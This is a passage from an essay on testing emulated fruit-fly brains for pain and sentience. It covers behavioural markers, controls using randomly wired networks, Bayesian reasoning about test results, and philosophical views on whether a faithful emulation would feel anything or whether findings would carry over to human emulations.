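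This is good evidence that flies become hypersensitive, but only modest evidence that they feel pain. Khuong and colleagues found that inhibitory cells were lost in the nerve cord and not in the brain, and a reflex can become more sensitive without any feeling. However, stimulating a leg triggered an escape response only if the brain was involved. According to *Descending control of nociception in insects?*, it is unknown how signals from an insect's brain affect this kind of sensitisation.

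Researchers can study sleep without hurting the fly. Brown and colleagues count sleep that resembles human dreaming sleep as a possible marker, and flies seem to have more than one kind of sleep. In *Experimentally induced active and quiet sleep engage non-overlapping transcriptional programs in Drosophila* (2023), Anthoney, Tainton-Heap and colleagues used light to switch on sleep-promoting neurons in 87 flies and gave another 85 flies gaboxadol, a drug designed for human insomnia. Both methods increased sleep by similar amounts but affected the brain differently. In recordings from nine flies, gaboxadol reduced the number of active neurons and made their activity less connected. Sleep brought on by light left the brain about as active as it is in a waking fly. Flies that fall asleep naturally seem to have about five minutes of this active sleep before quiet sleep begins. To check that flies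 on gaboxadol were asleep, the team blew a puff of air at them once a minute, which may disturb flies but shouldn't injure them.

In their review of this research, *Current Evidence for Sleep States in Drosophila*, Colt and Harbison (2026) conclude that flies probably have at least two sleep states, but that researchers haven't agreed on how to define them. Active sleep doesn't show that flies dream.

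Current models would be useless for this test. Shiu and colleagues ran theirs for one second at a time, while *Dynamics of glia and neurons regulate homeostatic rest, sleep and feeding behavior* reports that a fly's rest typically lasts around 20 minutes. Their model is also silent when nobody stimulates it, so it would look like a fly in permanent quiet sleep.

A third marker is learning to link two stimuli separated by a gap in time. Researchers call this trace conditioning because the brain has to keep some trace of the first stimulus until the second arrives (Dylla, Galili and colleagues, 2013, *Trace conditioning in insects*).

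Flies can learn to connect two events separated by a gap in time. Grover, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila*, trained flies in virtual reality to connect something they saw with heat that came after a gap. A university press release, *Fruit flies possess more sophisticated cognitive abilities than previously known* (2022), reports that dopamine responses in the flies' brains came progressively earlier during training, until they anticipated the heat. In *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence*, flies learned to avoid a colour that came before an electric shock. Smells can linger in the apparatus and fill the gap, so that the fly doesn't need to remember anything, and using a colour avoids this problem.

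These experiments used heat or shocks, but learning doesn't always require punishment. *Twists to Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila* (Okray and Waddell, 2025) describes standard experiments in which flies learn to approach a smell that came with a reward. Researchers could add a gap between the smell and the reward. They would have to show that living flies can learn this before they could count failure against an emulation.

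Tests of trade-offs between harm and reward usually involve something noxious, such as heat or a shock, but a gentler test could use a bad taste.

The model by Shiu and colleagues already does something like this. Its poorly understood taste neurons suppress feeding when the sugar is weak but can't fully suppress it when the sugar is strong. So a network of identical neurons that can't learn, and that does nothing unless stimulated, can produce feeding despite an aversive input if the reward is large enough. Very few people would conclude that the network feels anything. Such a tradeoff may not need a central place to compare good and bad, since in living flies bitter signals block the sugar pathway just before it reaches the motor neurons.

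This suggests that the simplest trade-offs are too easy a test for pain, though it doesn't refute trade-offs as a marker, because a bad taste is not an injury. A stricter test could require the animal to accept more heat when it is hungrier, or less heat after a bad experience in the same place.

Responses to drugs can be markers too. If an injured animal reacts less to harm after a painkiller, or seeks the painkiller out, this may suggest that the injury hurt. Both tests need an injury or another noxious stimulus, and researchers have to check that the drug didn't just make the animal sluggish.

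Anaesthetics are easier to study harmlessly, because researchers can record the brain while the animal goes under. Anthoney and colleagues report that the anaesthetic isoflurane makes flies unresponsive without reducing their overall brain activity. The drug instead makes the activity less connected and less varied, so a test that only measured the amount of activity would miss the effect. The dose also matters. In *Oscillatory brain activity in spontaneous and induced sleep stages in flies*, three doses of gaboxadol all made flies stop moving, but only the highest reliably weakened the electrical activity that the researchers recorded in the brain.

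To give a drug to an emulation, researchers would have to change the model in the way they think the drug changes a brain. Gaboxadol mimics an inhibitory signal, so they could add inhibition throughout the network. This would have no effect in a model whose neurons are already silent.

| Marker | Does the test need a noxious stimulus? | What current fly models lack |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting hypersensitivity | Yes, an injury and then heat | Astrocytes and cell death; the nerve cord in brain-only models |
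| Active and quiet sleep | No | Spontaneous activity, neuromodulators, support cells |
| Learning across a gap | Usually heat or shock, though a reward might work | Any ability to learn |
| Trade-offs between harm and reward | Yes, but a bad taste could replace it in a simpler test | Hunger and memory; the simplest trade-offs already work |
| Response to painkillers | Yes | Many of the receptors that drugs act on |
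| Response to anaesthetics | No | Spontaneous activity and many drug targets |

### One test on four versions of the fly

The injury test is a good one to work through, because researchers already know how living flies behave and much of the reason why. A study could compare four versions of the fly:

1. **Living flies**, with and without an amputated leg. The published results might be enough, which would avoid injuring any more flies.
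2. **The emulation**, including the nerve cord, with and without damage to the nerve from the same leg.
3. **A shuffled version**, with the same neurons and the same overall mix of connection strengths, but random wiring.
4. **A version without the suspected mechanism**. In this case, the inhibitory cells can't die after the injury.

The shuffled version tests whether the fly's organisation matters. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* reports an earlier comparison of this kind, between a network of about 20,000 fly neurons and a randomised version of that network.

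A shuffled fly could easily fail to become hypersensitive just because it never jumps. Shuffling the connection strengths in the model by Shiu and colleagues nearly always stopped sugar from moving the proboscis, so most shuffled flies probably wouldn't jump at any temperature. Researchers should therefore make many shuffled versions and tune each one until, like a healthy fly, it jumps at 42°C but not at 38°C. If they train a controller to turn the emulation's signals into jumps, they should train one for each shuffled version in the same way. Otherwise the emulation might do better only because its controller was trained on its signals.

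Researchers shouldn't tune any version of the emulation on data from injured flies. If it became hypersensitive because they had trained it to, the result would be no more informative than a script that makes a simulated fly jump at 38°C after losing a leg.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as a pass before they run anything. A model has many settings, and someone who can change them after seeing the results will probably find a combination that passes. Zanichelli and colleagues note that brain emulation has no standard criteria for evaluating models, so the researchers would have to write their own. For example, a version could pass only if:

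- before the injury, it tries to escape at 42°C but rarely at 38°C;
- one day after the injury, it escapes no more often at 38°C than uninjured copies do;
- seven days after the injury, it escapes at least twice as often at 38°C as uninjured copies do;
- injured and uninjured copies still walk equally fast and escape equally often at 42°C.

"Twice as often" is only an example, and the real threshold should be based on how much groups of living flies vary. The last condition rules out a network that has merely become overactive.

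A thousand runs of the emulation would all test the same fly. The runs would differ only in their random inputs, so they would share any oddities of the one animal researchers mapped. Building emulations from both the male and the female maps would help a little, but the sample would still be only two flies.

Simulating a week would also be slow. The model by Shiu and colleagues took about five minutes to simulate one second on a single processor thread. At that speed, a week would take nearly six years. Graphics processors are much faster, but a more detailed model would need more computing for each simulated second.

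A simpler study could skip the week and directly delete 40% of the relevant inhibitory cells in both the emulation and the shuffled versions. The fourth version would have the damaged nerve but keep its inhibitory cells. The conditions about timing would no longer apply. This study wouldn't require astrocytes and could use a fairly simple model of the brain and nerve cord. It would test whether losing the cells makes the fly hypersensitive, but not whether the injury would have killed them.

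In either study, the results from living flies are the reference. They become hypersensitive after an injury, and they don't if the inhibitory cells survive. The other three versions could produce these patterns:

| Emulation | Shuffled versions | Mechanism removed | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The emulation matches living flies, and the fly's wiring matters. The marker is not trivially easy. |
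| Pass | Pass | Fail | Losing inhibitory cells makes even a random network hypersensitive. The marker is too easy. |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The emulation becomes hypersensitive for a different reason than living flies do. Its fidelity is too low for this test. |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Something that all the versions share, perhaps the simulated body, produces the behaviour. The marker is too easy or the scoring is faulty. |
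| Fail | Fail | Fail | The emulation lacks something that hypersensitivity requires. This is not evidence that it feels nothing. |
| Fail | Pass | Pass or fail | There is probably a mistake in the emulation or the tuning. |

The second pattern seems quite likely to follow merely from how networks work. Inhibition keeps activity in check in most networks, so a random network that loses 40% of its inhibitory cells may well start reacting to weaker heat.

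If the shuffled fly passed, that would also be the most useful result, because it is a much clearer case of a subject that feels nothing than Irvine's worms are. Hardly anyone thinks a randomly wired network on an ordinary computer is in pain, so nearly everyone could agree that the test gave a false positive.

Suppose someone gives an emulation a 20% chance of being sentient, and thinks that 80% of sentient systems would pass the injury test but only 10% of non-sentient ones would. If the emulation passes, their probability that it is sentient should rise to 67%. But if half the shuffled versions also pass, and this person raises their estimate for non-sentient systems from 10% to 50%, the emulation's pass should raise the probability only to 29%. These numbers are invented, but testing shuffled versions would let people replace one of their guesses with a measurement.

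The marker might still be more useful for animals than for emulations, since no living animal has random wiring. But if a behaviour doesn't require anything like a fly's organisation, it is harder to see why it should be a sign of feeling in a fly.

The first pattern would be less decisive. It would show that the emulation reproduces one response to injury for roughly the right reason, but it is much harder to tell whether this is any evidence of feeling.

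Researchers could begin with the taste trade-off, which requires no injury and works in an existing model. They would tune shuffled versions to feed on sugar, add an unpleasant taste, and see how many still feed when the sugar is strong enough. For the fourth version, they could remove the inhibitory connections between the unpleasant taste and the feeding pathway. They should also vary the model's assumption about glutamate, a common signalling chemical that can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. Shiu and colleagues treated it as always inhibitory. When they assumed it was excitatory, unpleasant tastes no longer suppressed feeding, so the trade-off would disappear even with the original connections intact.

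## Whether tests on an emulation can show that it feels anything

Suppose an emulated fly passes the injury test, and both the randomly wired versions and the one without the suspected mechanism fail. Researchers still wouldn't know whether the emulated fly felt the injury. Two people certain that living flies feel pain could still disagree about the emulation, because one thinks feeling depends on how a brain is organised and the other thinks it depends on living cells.

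### Borrowing tests from biology

Researchers developed most of their markers of consciousness by studying people and animals. Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, describes two problems with applying such markers to machines. Both concern Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. In terms of odds, the rule is:

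**odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a conscious system shows the marker, divided by the chance that a non-conscious system shows it. In the earlier injury test, the odds of sentience were 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) and the likelihood ratio was 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Passing the test therefore raised the odds to 8 to 4 (a 67% chance).

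Nobody can check whether such figures are well calibrated for artificial systems. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and they can check this by recording the weather. To check the 67%, researchers would need many artificial systems with that score and an independent way of knowing which were conscious. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about behavioural tests in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They write that because no AI system has been confirmed to be conscious, any test risks either borrowing uncritically from humans or presupposing what it is meant to detect.

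This leaves a lot of room for disagreement, as their own model shows. It combines a person's confidence in different theories of consciousness with evidence about a particular system. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on which theories the person favours and how they read the evidence. Each figure can follow logically from its assumptions, but nobody can check any of them against the truth.

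Koch accepts that researchers don't always need to know for certain which systems are conscious, because they can compare methods they partly trust on cases they broadly agree about. Randomly wired fly emulations could serve as the non-conscious cases, but there is no artificial system that nearly everyone thinks is conscious.

The transfer problem would remain even if researchers had perfected their tests on living things. Suppose they knew that every infant, mouse, octopus and brain-injured patient that showed a certain marker was conscious. To apply the marker to a computer, they would still need what Koch calls a bridge assumption, that the marker's link to experience also holds in computers. Functionalism would provide one, as long as the computer has the organisation that matters and not just something that resembles it. But the biological evidence can't show that functionalism is true,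 because all the systems in it are biological.

Koch proposes testing the bridge assumption piece by piece, and isn't arguing that machines can't be conscious. The iterative natural kind strategy moves outwards from healthy adults but has no way to measure how far a machine is from them. Koch suggests comparing systems by their material, causal organisation (what affects what, including across different scales) and dynamics, such as whether they change continuously or in steps. Researchers would vary these and see which markers still behave as they do in animals.

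Researchers could run the same fly brain wiring on an ordinary processor and on a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits physically resemble a network of neurons. They might also grow living neurons in a dish and connect them to a simulated environment, as one team has done with cortical cells. In living flies, the anaesthetic isoflurane stops the animal from responding and makes its brain activity less connected. If a simulated anaesthetic had only one of these effects on the chip, researchers would have less reason to treat connected activity in the chip as a sign of experience.

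If the markers behaved the same way in every material, that would remove one objection to using them on machines. Koch stresses that it wouldn't show that the markers indicate experience in machines. A marker has to behave the same way in every material to indicate the same thing in all of them, but it could behave the same way and still accompany experience only in living cells.

### A faithful copy passes either way

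Emulations are especially hard to test for consciousness because their makers are trying to reproduce what the animal does. If they succeed, the emulated fly will respond to injury as a living fly does, whether or not it feels anything. Suppose living flies pass the injury test 80% of the time. A faithful emulation will also pass 80% of the time, whether it feels pain or nothing. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 80%, which is 1, so a pass leaves the odds at 1 to 4 and the probability at 20%.

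The earlier figure of 67% depended on assuming that only 10% of non-sentient systems would pass. That is reasonable for random networks, which have no particular reason to behave like injured flies, but not for a faithful copy. Measuring how often random networks pass doesn't fix this, because the relevant comparison is with a faithful copy that feels nothing, and nobody knows how to identify one.

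The same problem affects every marker based on what a system does, including learning across a gap, trading off harm against reward, and something like active sleep. It also affects measurements of the emulated neurons' activity, since a faithful emulation reproduces that too. More tests of this kind don't help, because each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

In practice, researchers won't know how faithful their emulation is, so they can learn something from a pass. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that living flies are sentient and a 50% chance that the emulation is faithful. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an unfaithful emulation feels nothing. If a faithful emulation would pass a test 90% of the time and an unfaithful one 10% of the time, one pass raises the chance that the emulation is faithful from 50% to 90%. If it passes three independent tests of this kind, the chance rises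 to about 99.9%.

How likely the emulation is to be sentient then depends on whether a faithful copy of a sentient animal would be sentient too. People could reasonably give very different answers:

| Chance that a faithful copy keeps the animal's sentience | Chance that the emulation is sentient, before testing | After one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (a convinced functionalist) | 19% | 34% | 38% |
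| 50% (someone undecided) | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 5% (a sceptic) | 1% | 1.8% | 2% |

Passing the tests roughly doubles everyone's estimate that the emulation feels anything, because it makes the emulation more likely to be faithful. It doesn't bring anyone closer to agreement, since the functionalist's estimate is 19 times the sceptic's before and after. The undecided person's estimate will never go above 20%, however many tests the emulation passes, because that is their estimate for a perfect copy.

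### Is fidelity enough?

A functionalist can accept all of this without concern, because if the right organisation is sufficient for experience, evidence that an emulation has a fly's organisation is also evidence that it has whatever feelings a fly has. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively take this view in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* and hold that sufficiently accurate emulations of human brains would be conscious.

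They also think a good theory of consciousness should help explain why people talk about consciousness at all. This counts in favour of functionalism. Suppose an emulated person complained of a headache for exactly the same internal reasons as the original, but felt nothing. Feeling the headache would then seem unnecessary to explain the complaint, and it would be a strange coincidence that the original person's complaints were true.

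A sceptic could answer that the original's headache is a biological process that causes the complaint, and that a different process in the computer has the same effects, just as an electric motor can turn the same wheels as a petrol engine without burning anything. I think the functionalist's argument is stronger, but neither argument relies on any fact that researchers could learn by emulating a fly.

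Even functionalists need to decide how closely an emulation must match the animal. Chandaria and colleagues define the critical level for consciousness as the coarsest description of a system that still includes everything relevant to experience. If only the broad flow of information matters, a model with very simple neurons might be enough. If processes inside each cell matter too, an emulation could behave exactly like a fly and still lack something experience requires. To judge whether an emulation feels anything, a functionalist should therefore look at its internal activity as well as its behaviour.

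Functionalists also disagree about which kind of organisation produces experience, and emulations could provide evidence about this. Some favour a global workspace that shares information across the brain, while others think local feedback loops are enough. Researchers could cut the long-range connections in one copy of an emulated fly and the local loops in another, then give both copies the same tests. Suppose most of the markers disappear without the long-range connections but remain without the loops. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two theories might think this result was 60% likely if the workspace theory is right and 15% likely if the feedback theory is right. The likelihood ratio is 4, so their confidence in the workspace theory should rise from 50% to 80%.

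This reasoning assumes that the markers disappear because the experience does. A defender of local loops could reply that the first copy still feels pain but can no longer act on it, like a conscious patient who can't respond to a doctor. The experiment would still be useful, but less decisive than the 80% suggests.

Failed tests are informative too. In the example above, a single failure would lower the chance that the emulation is faithful from 50% to 10%, and the undecided person's estimate of its sentience from 10% to 2%. The 2% is probably too low, since badly working simulated legs could make an emulated fly fail, and an imperfect copy might still feel something. If the fly starts passing once the modellers add astrocytes, they have learned that these cells matter for the behaviour.

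People who are sure that software feels nothing can also learn from these experiments, because an emulation is a scientific model of the living animal. Meteorologists can likewise learn about storms from a simulation that produces no rain. If an emulated fly reduced to a short reflex still passed a pain test, these sceptics should think it less likely that living flies feel pain.

### Views on which the copy might feel nothing

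Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He thinks a simulation is guaranteed to produce the thing it simulates only if that thing is itself a computation. A simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, but simulated rain doesn't make anything wet. If consciousness is more like rain, an emulated fly that passes the injury test simulates pain accurately but doesn't feel it.

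Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, point out that a simulated calculator really does add numbers. Someone who argues that a simulated brain feels nothing because a simulated storm makes nothing wet has assumed that consciousness is like rain rather than addition.

Seth's more substantial reasons come from biology. He thinks emotional experience is closely tied to how the brain regulates the body to keep it alive. Even single neurons have to maintain themselves, and some of their firing may protect them from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so it is hard to separate the signals they send from the work of staying alive. An emulated fly doesn't have to keep itself alive in this way, because its simulated energy level could drop to zero without affecting the computer.

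This is good evidence that signalling and survival are hard to separate in animals. It is weaker evidence that experience requires both, since evolution could have combined them for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Seth acknowledges that his case "may well be wrong" and allows that a machine might be conscious if it were alive in some relevant sense.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes a more moderate view, held by Milinkovic and Aru, that brains do compute, but in a distinctive way. Continuous changes and sudden events influence each other, as when a neuron's voltage drifts until the cell fires. Processes at every scale, from molecules to the whole brain, also depend on one another and on a limited supply of energy. A model with one simple equation per neuron leaves most of this out, so on this view, passing a test would be little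 evidence that it feels anything. Milinkovic and Aru would presumably be more interested if hardware that physically had these features passed.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* objects that Milinkovic and Aru haven't yet established why consciousness would need these features, which might just be how animals happen to produce it. Koch's comparisons, such as running the same fly model on analogue hardware and on a digital computer, could show whether a behaviour depends on continuous dynamics, but not whether experience does.

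Supporters of integrated information theory would look at the hardware. The theory measures how far a physical system affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an example from Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, two proponents of the theory. A small network scores above zero, but a larger network that does the same job by passing signals in only one direction scores zero. According to the theory, the second network has no experience, even though it behaves just like the first.

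In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) extend this to computers. They had a basic computer perfectly simulate simple systems of on-off units. By the theory's measure, the computer didn't have the same experience as the system it simulated, whatever that system's function was. They conclude that a computer might simulate the neurons in a human brain without reproducing the person's experience.

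*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a computer running an emulation would probably break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever its software. But an artificial brain, even one made of silicon, would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural brain.

According to integrated information theory, an emulated fly might be conscious when run on a neuromorphic chip wired like the fly's brain but not when run on an ordinary processor, even if the results of every test were identical. Researchers would reach that conclusion by analysing the two machines, so injuring the emulated fly would add nothing. The test results would also do little to show whether the theory is right. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information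 Theory* that confidence in applying the theory to machines should depend on how well it has done in tests on humans.

Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks all these views go beyond the evidence. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), he argues that nobody can explain why any physical process feels like something. Without such an explanation, researchers can only find out which processes accompany experience in living things. An emulated fly might pass a test because it feels pain, or because it reproduces the processes of a fly in pain without feeling any, and the evidence doesn't favour either possibility.

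McClelland argues that our evidence for any theory of consciousness comes from organisms. A theory limited to organisms can't be used to judge whether a machine is conscious, and extending it to machines goes beyond the evidence. He leaves open that the question could be answered one day, but sees no good reason to expect the necessary breakthrough soon.

The undecided person in the table gives a 50% chance that a faithful copy keeps the animal's sentience. But an agnostic like McClelland thinks the evidence doesn't support any figure, so he has no starting odds to put into Bayes' rule.

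McClelland's reason for drawing the line between organisms and machines is less clear. Human evidence can't show whether a global workspace is sufficient for consciousness in general or only in mammals, yet he allows cautious conclusions about other animals. A fly shares our kind of cells, while an accurate human emulation would share our organisation. Drawing the line at organisms requires a reason to think that sharing cells matters more, and McClelland's own argument suggests that nobody has one.

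### What an ideal science would conclude

Dung, in *Consciousness without biology*, tries to get past this stalemate by asking what scientists would conclude if they had unlimited time and never made mistakes. He calls this the anticipatory argument:

1. If an ideal application of the natural kind strategy would conclude that some possible AI systems are conscious, then some possible AI systems are conscious.
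2. An ideal application of the strategy would conclude this.

Therefore, some possible AI systems are conscious.

To support the second premise, Dung imagines "psychological duplicates", machines made of ordinary computer materials that behave exactly like humans and share their broad functional organisation. A very accurate human emulation would presumably be one. Scientists who studied humans and duplicates would find the same reports, the same kinds of learning and attention, and the same mechanisms behind them. The duplicates would lack only biological features, such as a cortex or certain brain rhythms.

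A scientist who thinks consciousness is biological then has two options. They could explain the same abilities differently in humans and duplicates, which is needlessly complicated. Or they could accept that one mechanism explains the abilities in both, but deny that it is consciousness. Dung thinks the second option abandons the natural kind strategy, which would identify consciousness with the shared mechanism, as doctors identify hepatitis by its virus.

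This is a good argument against anyone who accepts the strategy but insists, without giving a reason, that consciousness requires biology. When two theories fit the same observations, scientists often prefer the simpler one, and there is no obvious reason to do otherwise when studying consciousness.

The weak point is the appeal to simplicity. A shared explanation is attractive when a resemblance would otherwise be a coincidence, but an emulation resembles a brain because engineers copied the brain. A good computer model of a hurricane has the same pattern of winds as the real one for the same reason, and that doesn't show that the model is wet. Dung could reply that we recognise hurricanes partly by their water, whereas we recognise consciousness by things that the duplicate shares, such as reports. But each of us also knows consciousness from our own experience, and the dispute is about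 whether the duplicate has any.

Dung deliberately leaves out this first-person evidence, and says that his argument doesn't extend to integrated information theory, which starts from it. He also assumes that scientists could in principle find out whether machines can be conscious. If the problem McClelland raises is permanent, the first premise fails. Dung's duplicates are also copies of humans, who can report what they see, while an emulated fly would share far fewer of the signs that make the argument persuasive.

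### Disputes that emulated animals could narrow

Dung's argument also depends on duplicates being possible, which some philosophers doubt. Rosa Cao suggests that there may be no useful level of description between an animal's behaviour and its detailed biology. If so, there would be no broad organisation that someone could copy to duplicate a mind. Seth cites her example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes. An artificial replacement for a neuron would have to detect the chemical in an impractically large number of places.

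Emulated animals would be a good way to test Cao's suggestion. If a fly model with fairly simple neurons matched living flies in learning, sleep and response to injury, the suggestion would look much less plausible, at least for flies. It would look more plausible if the model kept failing until the modellers added one chemical process after another. Seth mentions mathematical measures of whether large-scale brain activity can be predicted without knowing the small-scale details. These would be easier to apply to an emulation, where researchers can record every variable, but researchers would first have to show that the emulation's small-scale details were accurate.

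Seth doubts that a silicon brain could behave exactly like a living one, and he uses this doubt against the well-known argument that someone whose neurons were gradually replaced with chips would remain conscious. A faithful emulated fly would weaken his objection by making the doubt harder to maintain, but it wouldn't refute his conclusion. In the strongest version of his view, consciousness depends on living material itself, so even a perfect digital copy would feel nothing.

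No test on a faithful emulation could settle whether organisation is sufficient for experience. A functionalist, Seth and a supporter of integrated information theory would all expect a faithful copy of a fly to behave like a fly, so when it does, none of them has a reason to change their mind about functionalism.

A functionalist and a sceptic who disagree about whether an emulation is conscious might still agree about which of its states would be unpleasant if it felt anything. McClelland recommends research on conditional questions like this, because answering them doesn't require knowing whether the system is conscious. Suppose an emulated fly learns to avoid whatever comes before a certain state, gives up food to end it, and does neither once researchers have blocked the pathway from an injured leg. Both could conclude that the state would be bad for the fly if the fly were conscious.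 A test for distress could be useful in this limited sense even if nobody ever agreed on a test for consciousness.

McClelland wants such answers mainly to help developers avoid creating systems that would have bad experiences if they were conscious. A faithful copy of an animal that can suffer would be such a system, so his rule would forbid making the emulation researchers wanted to study.

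## Whether findings from an emulated fly would apply to an emulated human

Someone who believes that software can feel pain may still doubt that a test developed on an emulated fly would work on an emulated human. The test would have to survive a change of species as well as the change from cells to a computer. There are four cases to consider, and people agree about only one of them:

| | Living | Emulated |
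|---|---|---|
| **Fly** | Disputed | Disputed |
| **Human** | Conscious and able to suffer | Disputed |

The argument for testing animal emulations first uses the top row to learn about the bottom right corner. Researchers give a test to living flies and emulated flies, see what changes, and allow for the same change when they go from living humans to emulated ones. This relies on the following assumption:

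**Moving from a living fly to an emulated fly changes how well the test works in the same way as moving from a living human to an emulated human.**

Nobody can measure a test's accuracy (its sensitivity and specificity) in flies, because nobody knows which flies feel anything. Researchers can only measure how the flies' results change, so they also have to assume that the results are a good guide to the test's accuracy.

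Suppose, with invented figures, that a test scores the complexity of brain activity. Living flies score 60 when awake and emulated flies score 45, so emulation has cut the score by a quarter. The cutoff for consciousness in living people is 40, so researchers lower it by a quarter, to 30, for emulated people. But if emulating a human actually cuts the score in half, someone who scored 56 when alive scores 28 as an emulation. Researchers then conclude that the emulation is unconscious, even if it is as conscious as the original person was.

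In *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, Negro and Mudrik discuss when it is reasonable to carry a finding from one population to another. If you drop a chicken's egg and it breaks, you can safely predict that a seagull's egg will break too, because the shells are made of much the same material. A programme that supplied food and taught mothers about nutrition worked in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but a similar one failed in Bangladesh, where families divided responsibility for children's nutrition differently. A finding is safer to carry over when researchers know why it holds and can check that the same reason applies in the new population.

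Some effects of emulation should be the same in any species. If a computer rounds off small electrical signals, it will do so whether the signals belong to a fly or a person. Other effects come from what the modellers leave out or have to guess, and these effects could easily differ between species.

### How a human differs from a fly

The most obvious difference between flies and humans is how their brains are organised. A fly has no cortex and no thalamus, the relay station that exchanges signals with the cortex in mammals. If a test for humans depends on that exchange, testing an emulated fly can't show whether an emulation preserves it.

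Wiring can differ a lot even between animals that look alike. *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species* found extensive differences in how two worm species connect their neurons, without obvious changes in the neurons' overall shape. The two species did share some connections, which involved 88% of their neuron types. A fly and a human have much less in common than these two worms do.

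Flies are also quite similar to one another. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compared three brain hemispheres from two flies. When two types of neuron shared more than ten synapses (points of contact) in one hemisphere, they were also connected in the others over 90% of the time. These strong connections were 16% of the total but contained about 79% of the synapses. An emulation built from one fly's map should therefore do much of what other flies do, and researchers can check it against experiments on other flies.

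This check is less adequate for a human emulation, which has to reproduce one particular person. Some of that person's memories and fears presumably depend on connections that nobody else has. It isn't clear how much human wiring varies in general. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* notes that many studies have found structural and functional differences between people's brains, although its own measurements of synapses in one region varied little from person to person.

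Fly brains also differ from one another. The fly's learning centre receives largely random connections from the smell system, and one of the two mapped flies had about a third more of the centre's main cells than the other. Researchers could check whether such differences matter by emulating several flies and giving them all the same test. If the result depended on which fly they had copied, there would be little reason to expect it to hold for humans.

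Learning makes the problem worse, because an error that scrambled learned connections might have little effect on a fly's walking or feeding but could leave an emulated person confused and terrified. Researchers who had only checked whether their flies walked and fed normally wouldn't know to look for such an error.

The emulation method would probably change too. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that mapping ever larger brains will become feasible, but that recordings of single cells in those brains will stay limited. The makers of a human emulation would therefore have to infer more of its settings from anatomy than the makers of a fly emulation would. The two emulations would then have different flaws, even if perfect emulation affected both species in the same way.

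People suffer in ways that flies probably can't. An emulated person sitting comfortably in a simulated room might be grieving for a family they will never see again or dreading what the laboratory will do tomorrow. A test for reactions to injury would not detect this suffering. Grief and pain may share a general sign of distress that a test could detect, but researchers couldn't learn this from flies, which presumably don't grieve.

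### Which findings to trust

These differences matter much more for some findings than for others. From the most to the least likely to carry over, the main kinds are:

| Finding from an emulated fly | How well it should carry over to an emulated human |
|---|---|
| A laboratory method, such as comparing an emulation with randomly wired versions | Very well |
| A fault in the software | Very well, if the human emulation uses the same software |
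| A marker that randomly wired versions also show | Well, as a reason to distrust the marker |
| The mechanism behind a marker | Only if humans have a similar mechanism |
| A threshold, such as the score that counts as distress | Poorly |
| A verdict of "no distress found" | Worst of all |

Software faults could be among the most useful discoveries. For example, a program might restore a saved fly emulation with its sensory signals stuck at their last value, so that a brief shock never ends. The same code would do this to an emulated person. Researchers could fix the fault without a theory of consciousness, even if the two brains were nothing alike.

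Methods for checking tests should carry over for a similar reason. van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, shows how to find errors in a test without knowing whether the system taking it is conscious. The test comes from research on people listening for a faint sound. Global workspace theory predicts that brain responses near the limit of hearing will fall into two groups, depending on whether the sound reaches the workspace, instead of varying smoothly. A version for language models replaces the sound with a text about an unnamed concept, and the volume with the number of clues in the text.

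The human test assumes that every item becomes detectable at the same strength, but some concepts need more clues than others. A given number of clues may be enough for the model to identify some concepts but not others, so its responses can look like two groups even if the response to each concept varies smoothly.

To measure how often this happens, van Rooyen generated 12,000 sets of artificial data in which the responses varied smoothly. The human test's statistical models, carried over unchanged, wrongly found two groups in 989 of them. Where concepts differed most, the models were wrong 651 times out of 1,000. An adapted version made no such mistakes and found two groups in 599 of 600 sets that had them, though these were easy cases. The adapted version isn't ready, because its margins of error were often too narrow. The test also concerns whether information is available for report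 and use, not whether the system feels anything.

Researchers could practise this kind of check on fly emulations and then repeat it on a human emulation. They would have to measure the error rates again for the human emulation, as van Rooyen did for language models.

A marker of consciousness that randomly wired networks show is probably too easy to meet, in emulated humans as well as flies. The human version could be more demanding, but someone would have to demonstrate that it is.

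A verdict of "no distress found" is much less reliable because it can arise in many ways. The fly may feel nothing, the emulation may lack something the living fly has, or the test may miss the kind of distress the fly is in. Negro and Mudrik argue that a negative result often tells us less than a positive one. For example, if consciousness comes in degrees, a test may miss any state below the level it was built to detect.

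A verdict of no distress is also the most dangerous one to get wrong. Owners who wrongly believe that an emulated person isn't in distress may stop looking for it, run more copies and treat every complaint as imitation. If a test wrongly finds distress, the owners pay for unneeded protection, but the expense gives them a reason to check the result. In the earlier example, failing to protect a sentient emulation meant a loss of 100 units, while protecting one that feels nothing meant a loss of 10.

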